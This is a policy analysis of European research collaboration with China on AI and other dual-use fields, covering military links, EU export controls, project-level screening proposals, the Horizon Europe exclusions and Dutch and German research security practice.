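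Other counts have the same difficulty. Six in ten Swedish higher education institutions have agreements with Chinese universities linked to military activities, according to *Several Swedish universities are linked to the Chinese military* (2026) by ISDP, a Stockholm research institute. Many of these agreements are general, such as those on student exchanges, and only some count as high-risk.

A more basic objection is that most of this research is public, so PLA engineers can read it whether or not a Chinese scientist helped write it. The researchers accept this and conclude that blunt restrictions won't stop knowledge from spreading. If a European scientist would have published the same result alone, stopping the collaboration doesn't keep it from the PLA.

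They still think that working together can pass on more than what is published, because "meaningful knowledge transfers" may happen during the research itself. Co-authors learn things that seldom appear in papers, such as which approaches failed, how to prepare the data and how to get the code to run. Some also train students who stay in the field for decades. This is plausible, but the study makes the point in one sentence, and its authors say elsewhere that nobody can quantify what passes through formal partnerships.

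The study's laboratory profiles support the idea more than its paper counts do. From 1997, French scientists helped build up Chinese computer science through a joint laboratory known as LIAMA, which at its peak connected 18 laboratories in the two countries. Its Chinese host, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, credits LIAMA with its brain atlas. The institute has also worked extensively with the police, and some of this work led to mass surveillance products, including iris and face recognition. The institute gained long-term skills, though it might well have acquired them anyway, and the documented harm comes from the police rather than the PLA.

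A German case has closer ties to the military. The Technical University of Berlin has a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is one of the Seven Sons and the PLA's main supplier of drones. The laboratory builds on 20 years of work on brain-computer interfaces and control theory. According to MERICS, it seems to focus heavily on drones, and almost all of the resulting papers and patents have come out of China. No particular drone can be traced to the laboratory, but the combination of partner, subject and patents suggests a military link much more strongly than co-authorship alone would.

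### What Europe gains

MERICS argues against cutting ties, mainly because China has become too good at AI for Europe to ignore. It also worries that isolation would make Chinese AI research more secretive. Joint papers often cover computer vision, in which China leads, and less often robotics, in which Europe is strong. The study also mentions joint work on drug discovery, early signs of cancer and saving energy in 5G networks.

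Joint papers get more citations than purely European ones, which the researchers take as a sign that Chinese co-authors improve European work. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they acknowledge, papers by international teams tend to get more citations in general, and a bigger team may simply have more colleagues who cite it.

China also pays for much of the research. About half of the papers disclose their funding, and close to 80 percent of the sources are Chinese. The study describes the 80 percent as a share of papers, but its chart counts grants, and a single paper can list several. Only seven papers reported money from China's national defence research programme. In an interview for Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses* (2023), Arcesati warned that the imbalance might let China influence what gets studied. The article also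 includes the counterargument that Europe is getting research that China pays for. Both can be true, and a European university manager told the researchers that the Chinese side usually wanted knowledge while the European side was more interested in the money.

Universities and their allies put more weight on the benefits. The Russell Group, which represents large research universities, said in evidence to the British parliament that collaboration with China was "essential" and that China has a quarter of the world's research and development workforce. The British Council report warned that research quality could fall if Britain turned away from China, according to Times Higher Education. These organisations have an interest in keeping Chinese partners and students, but the publication figures support their basic point.

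Investment was small by comparison. Chinese investors took part in 98 deals in European AI companies, or 1.2 percent of all deals in those companies. European investors took part in 81 deals in Chinese AI companies, or 3.7 percent of the total. The figure for Chinese investors is probably too low because some Chinese funds have their headquarters outside China.

### Advice and reactions

The researchers wanted European governments to jointly map their strengths and weaknesses in AI, spend more on research and start-ups, and train and keep more talent. They cited research on Germany which found that up to 70 percent of AI specialists with a first degree from China left the country after finishing a doctorate.

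For scientists considering a Chinese partner, the study proposed an advisory body that would bring together universities, companies, and specialists in security and China. The British and Dutch governments already had advisory services, and some German universities had their own teams. Two anecdotes from the interviews suggest that advice can work, though it helps only researchers who know to ask for it. After listening to security advice, a speech recognition researcher turned down iFlytek, a Chinese company that has built monitoring tools for the police, and a mathematician who works on target recognition dropped a plan to invite a Chinese expert on armed drones.

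Personnel screening is more contentious. The researchers suggested that governments consider refusing clearance for certain AI subjects to students from universities controlled by or linked to the PLA, the police ministry or the intelligence ministry. They also wanted screening to be narrow enough to avoid discrimination by nationality and blanket bans on institutions that do a lot of civilian research. These aims conflict because the Seven Sons have links with the PLA and also do plenty of civilian research, so a student's old university is a poor guide to what that student will do. Limiting the rule to certain subjects helps, but only if those subjects can be identified.

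Arcesati acknowledged the risk of discrimination in the interview but argued that Europe needed some protection for its research. She also wanted Chinese scientists in Europe to be part of the discussion, which makes sense because they probably write many of the joint papers. Science|Business led with the "clearly problematic" research and reported further down that a significant proportion of the papers with military-linked partners were about medical AI. It had asked the Bundeswehr University for comment, but the article did not include one.

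*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern, reporting that some European research programmes and suppliers are involved in systems in China and Israel that may be tied to surveillance or military uses. It also finds that health and life sciences are the largest area of AI research cooperation between the EU and the twelve partner countries studied.

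The researchers asked only for a scoping exercise on European investment in Chinese AI. Governments would first collect data on deals in sensitive sectors, then weigh the risks against what European investors learn in China. This caution fits the evidence, since the study found only a handful of worrying deals. In one, the British firm Aurora Private Equity co-led a 12.8 million euro funding round for Marknum, a data analytics company whose main customers are Chinese police bureaus, including some in Xinjiang. However, the study covered only private companies, so it missed any European money in publicly traded surveillance companies.

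## European export controls, research rules and the 2026 case for checking each project

European governments can limit what reaches the PLA by requiring export licences and by attaching conditions to research funding. Both work best on well-defined things, such as a machine or a grant, but AI research consists largely of code, data and conversations between colleagues, which are much harder to control.

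### Export licences and AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. The regulation's control list describes items mostly by their technical performance, and anyone exporting a listed item from the EU needs a licence. A researcher who emails controlled source code to a colleague in Wuhan is an exporter, so universities have to comply as well as companies, as *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, points out.

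Most AI software is not on the list, but a catch-all clause, Article 4, can still apply to unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence once the national authority warns that an item may be meant for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Another part of the article covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, and applies to every destination, including China.

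Basic research and information already in the public domain are exempt. Research is basic if its main purpose is to learn how something works, without a specific practical aim. A theoretical paper on why neural networks learn would normally qualify, but a program that picks out warships in radar images would not. The program would still need a licence only if it were on the control list or fell under a catch-all.

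Each member state issues its own export licences and can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Nouwens and Legarda report that in 2018 the Dutch government stopped companies from exporting components that could end up in Chinese surveillance cameras. Another member state could have allowed the export of the same components.

### An embargo that doesn't trigger the clause

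In 2018, Nouwens and Legarda correctly complained that the military end-use clause did not apply to China, even though the EU has had an arms embargo on the country since 1989. But they blamed the wrong document, the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on arms exports, which they called a political decision that predates the Maastricht Treaty. That treaty took effect in 1993, five years before the code. The code set criteria for arms exports to any country rather than imposing an embargo on China, and in 2008 the EU turned it into a binding common position.

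The embargo comes from a declaration that European leaders made in Madrid on 27 June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, classes it as a political declaration, like the EU's embargo on Egypt. The EU's other embargoes are legal acts of the Council, where the member governments meet. The Madrid declaration does not count for the end-use clause, which covers only embargoes imposed by a Council decision or common position, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or by a binding UN Security Council resolution.

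Nouwens and Legarda were criticising a 2009 regulation. The present one replaced it in September 2021 but kept the same gap. If a European company wants to sell unlisted image-recognition software to an arms factory in Myanmar, which is under a Council embargo, the military end-use clause applies. If the factory is in China, the clause does not apply, and the national authority has to find another legal basis for stopping the sale. The Council could close the gap by adopting the old embargo as a formal decision, but that takes unanimity, which is unlikely because of how much some member states value their trade with China.

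Nouwens and Legarda also overstated the clause's scope, writing that it requires a licence for every dual-use export to an embargoed country, when it covers unlisted items only if they are for a military end use. Their complaint that governments reported only refused licences is partly out of date, since the Commission's annual report must now include the number and value of licences granted. They also called the control list outdated. The Commission can amend it, but new entries usually follow agreement in international export-control groups, and software changes faster than those groups can agree.

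### Machines, software and knowledge

The 2023 study of joint AI research was more pessimistic. According to the study, governments could restrict trade in chips and chipmaking machines, as Japan, the Netherlands and the United States had agreed to do, but could not restrict knowledge in the same way. EU controls relevant to AI mostly covered hardware. The study called the existing regimes toothless against the risks of working with China on AI.

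The paper's best evidence is an interview with an export control officer at a European university, though it is one person's account of one institution. According to the officer, scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI work with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services, and most of it was not basic research. A national authority had recently ordered the officer to stop a project with a Chinese defence university because it involved unlisted AI software with a possible military use, so an authority can act when it wants to. MERICS names neither the country nor the legal basis. Those details would have been useful because the case might show how governments get around the embargo problem.

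The researchers suggested that governments consult industry and scientists, then consider new controls on trained models and on some AI software built for particular applications. Such controls would help with the kind of project the officer described but would do little about code that scientists post publicly online. They would make more sense for robotics, where Europe is strong, than for computer vision, where China already leads.

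### Judging projects as well as partners

Junusova and Hmaidi consider the problem from the university's side in their 2026 article for the MERICS and Kiel project on how China uses civilian technology to modernize its military. They argue that most Chinese research organisations now have ties to the military or the state security apparatus. A university that checks only the partner will therefore get a warning nearly every time, and can either refuse everybody or get used to ignoring the warnings. To separate a harmless project from a dangerous one, it also has to look at the technology and its likely uses. Junusova and Hmaidi call this project-level scrutiny and compare it to the way governments screen foreign investments.

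They don't say how many organisations "most" means, or what counts as a tie. The 2023 count of military-linked partners doesn't resolve this, because it counted papers rather than organisations. Ties also differ in strength. A good institutional check could grade them, but it still wouldn't show a university what a particular project is for.

In a case from the 2023 study, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield in England co-wrote a 2021 paper with colleagues at the Xi'an University of Posts and Telecommunications. The paper proposed a neural network that detects "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video, and the Chinese university runs joint laboratories with the police ministry. Few people would see a risk in the university's name, but the subject of the research would have given anyone who read the proposal good reason to ask about the partner.

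Research is harder to screen than investment, however. An investment is a transaction with a buyer, a price and a date, but joint AI papers mostly grow out of personal ties, so there is often no agreement to screen. The 2023 study also found about 6,000 such papers a year in AI alone. Even though one project can produce several papers, there would still be many decisions to make.

Junusova and Hmaidi admit that the checks will "not be cheap" and will burden universities whose budgets are already tight. They don't estimate the cost or say who should pay. The checks also require people who understand both the technology and the Chinese system. An earlier MERICS comment, *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China*, found that many European capitals know little about Chinese science policy. A small university without such people would probably use a list of forbidden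 partners instead, because that would cost less.

Hidden affiliations are a harder problem. Junusova and Hmaidi warn that more and more Chinese institutions conceal their military links and that China's space sector is becoming more opaque. This weakens checks on both institutions and projects, since a partner who hides an employer can also hide what the results are for. They offer no solution, but when checking the technology, the European side can at least judge what its own scientists would contribute without relying on the partner for information.

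### The satellite example

Junusova and Hmaidi illustrate the dilemma with earth observation satellites. Climate scientists use these to find places with high emissions, monitor hard-to-reach permafrost and wetlands, and compare trends across the world. China's Gaofen, Yunhai and Tianhui satellites help to estimate harvests and monitor ecosystems. But images that show crops also show roads, vehicles and ships. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use observation satellites to help conduct precision strikes.

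Their main Chinese example is the Yaogan satellite series, which Beijing describes as civilian but which also does military reconnaissance. They add that Chinese companies reportedly sold images of Ukraine and Africa to Russia. Yaogan is a strange choice because Nouwens and Legarda had already cited reports in 2018 that the PLA owns and operates these satellites. If those reports are right, Yaogan is a military system that Beijing labels civilian. That would show that Beijing's labels are unreliable, but not that civilian research reaches the military. The reported image sales don't show that either, and neither example involves a European scientist.

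On the European side, Junusova and Hmaidi cite BioClima, an EU project launched in 2025 under one of two "flagship initiatives" with China on climate and biodiversity. The Chinese state pays for the Chinese participants. Junusova and Hmaidi say that even this kind of cooperation is coming under scrutiny, but they don't apply their recommended check to BioClima or identify anything in it that would help the PLA.

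Such a check would look for work that could help the PLA. If the partners compare coarse maps of forest loss made from public data, the PLA gains almost nothing. If a European group helps to design a sharper sensor, or writes software that finds small objects in images automatically, the same climate project starts to look like reconnaissance research. The project could go ahead without that part, or the Europeans could share the finished maps but not the software. A check on the partner alone would not reveal these options. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a method for removing haze from images, which helps everyone who looks at the ground from space. Junusova and Hmaidi ask whether joint breakthroughs in climate science are acceptable if they also strengthen China's military. They say Europe must find trade-offs, but they don't say where it should draw the line.

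Refusing such projects would hurt European climate research. China emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, and Europe needs Chinese partners more now that the United States is retreating from the field. Junusova and Hmaidi make this point themselves, which is why they want selective engagement rather than a general ban.

Satellite internet is more straightforwardly dual-use, because the same network can carry a farmer's video call and a drone operator's commands. *Orbital Geopolitics* (Junusova, Arcesati and Hmaidi, February 2026) comes from a separate MERICS project that the German research ministry also funds. It describes China's plan for a network that links land, sea, air and space. Beijing has treated the network as a priority since 2016. The rise of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, shifted attention to fast connections, and its extensive use in Ukraine surprised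 the PLA and made the plan more urgent.

USCC's *The Final Frontier* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that military-civil fusion "erases the line" between military and civilian space activities. Taken literally, that would mean every project is military and checking them individually is pointless, but the forest maps suggest otherwise. Europe is also falling behind in satellite internet, which research checks can't fix. ISDP's *China's Military-Civil Fusion in Space* (2025) argues that China and the United States have already outpaced Europe in key space capabilities and that Europe depends on American providers.

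### What Horizon Europe now excludes

The European Commission adopted the 2026–2027 work programme for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, on 11 December 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). Chinese organisations now can't join most projects, even at their own expense. Chinese partners often had to bring their own funds already, as The Next Web's *The EU's strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) notes, so the change affects participation more than funding. Junusova and Hmaidi instead describe it as an exclusion from direct funding and date it to February 2026.

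The general annexes to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2026), in a version dated May 2026, set out the restrictions:

- Organisations established in China cannot take part in innovation actions, which develop prototypes and test products. This ban dates from 2023, according to Science|Business' *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026).
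- They cannot take part in research and innovation actions either, unless the subject is on a list of exceptions. The list includes climate science, biodiversity, food, pollution, oceans, cultural heritage and democracy. Health, digital technology and civil security are closed.
- Public universities under China's industry ministry, which means the Seven Sons of National Defence, cannot take part in anything, including climate research.
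- Companies in Europe that China controls cannot join innovation actions in ten critical fields, AI among them, where the call for proposals says so.

The first two bans also cover unfunded partners and subcontractors, though the Commission can make exceptions in individual cases. These annexes don't cover the European Research Council, which funds basic research under a separate work programme.

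The Commission justifies the broad bans mainly by citing the unwanted transfer of intellectual property and the lack of progress in talks with Beijing on fair conditions for innovation. Military-civil fusion is just one of the Chinese policies it lists, but is much more prominent in the reasons for barring the Seven Sons. That rule applies to universities under the industry ministry, so it misses the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA. As the rule is worded, the PLA's top university could still apply to join a project on soil or biodiversity, while Beihang could not. An evaluator would presumably object, but the rule doesn't require it.

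Environmental observation is also on the open list, as part of the research that supports the EU's climate and environmental programme. Chinese organisations can therefore still work in Horizon-funded projects on the technology that Junusova and Hmaidi chose as their example of a dual-use risk. The Commission sorts projects by subject and, for seven universities, by partner. These criteria are simpler to apply than a judgement on each project, but they misclassify some projects.

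*Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the security argument contradictory because Horizon Europe funds only civilian applications. But a project's civilian purpose doesn't limit what people do with the results, as the satellites show. The objection is stronger against the breadth of the ban, which shuts Chinese hospitals out of health projects that the PLA has little reason to care about.

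Others worry about what Europe will lose. *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, predicts in its headline that Europe "will pay the price". CEIAS, which is critical of Beijing's policy, warns that cutting Europe off from China would slow innovation while Europe is trying to catch up. The Commission has now gone further than MERICS advised in 2023, when MERICS argued against cutting ties and blanket bans. Junusova and Hmaidi mention the exclusion as a sign of growing awareness but don't discuss whether it fits with judging projects one by one.

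Horizon Europe covers only a small part of Europe's research. It has about 94 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, or some 13 billion a year. Governments across the EU budgeted nearly ten times as much for research and development in 2024 alone, at 128 billion. Horizon Europe's main work programme for 2026 and 2027 is smaller still, at 14 billion euros for the two years.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect on joint research with China. CEIAS counts only about 107 Horizon projects with a Chinese participant or partner, and China already pays for much of the joint work in AI. A professor in Munich can still write papers with a colleague in Harbin on a Chinese grant. The rules also avoid discrimination by nationality because they apply to organisations established in China, not to Chinese citizens. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher at a European university can therefore work on a Horizon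 AI project.

### Dutch and German practice

National rules therefore matter more than Horizon's. In 2024 member states backed EU recommendations on managing research risks, but most have not turned them into binding law, according to Junusova and Hmaidi. They write that Germany has done little, and single out the Netherlands for praise because its government set up a national Contact Point for Knowledge Security where researchers can get advice.

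Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, gave 3.5 million euros to a Dutch university laboratory that worked on search engines. According to the 2023 study, the public row that followed persuaded politicians and universities that they needed safeguards. By then the Netherlands was also preparing to screen people who wanted to work in sensitive fields. Such screening carries the risk of discrimination that the study warned about. Junusova and Hmaidi don't mention nationality. Their approach should in principle reduce that risk, since reviewers assess the work rather than the person's nationality, but only if they don't treat a Chinese name as a warning sign.

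Germany has done slightly more than "little" suggests. In their chapter on Germany in *Fragmented Europe*, a June report by a network of European think tanks, Bartsch and Wessling (2026) describe a research security framework that the German government agreed on at the end of 2025, with plans for a national platform. Universities and research associations have published guidelines, and the main research funding body now wants science to be as open as possible and as protected as necessary. Most of this is still guidance or plans. The chapter has more detail on Germany than Junusova and Hmaidi give, but it is not an outside check on their work, because Bartsch and Wessling also work at MERICS.

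It also explains why Germany moves slowly. In 2025, 205 German universities and colleges had partnerships with 338 Chinese ones. In a survey by the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, 55 percent of respondents called collaboration with China important or even essential for their research. Many German scientists invoke academic freedom and consider not working with China a risk in itself. Security officials want more caution, and cases such as RWTH Aachen University's projects with several of the Seven Sons have strengthened their case. CEIAS reports that Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands also came under scrutiny for dual-use research with military-linked partners.

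A binding check limits academic freedom in a way that advice does not, because a scientist can disregard advice and go ahead. The Commission plans to put research security into law through a European Research Area Act, which would force governments to choose between advice and binding checks. Junusova and Hmaidi call for "new levels of oversight", but they don't say whether a ministry or the university should make the final decision on a project.
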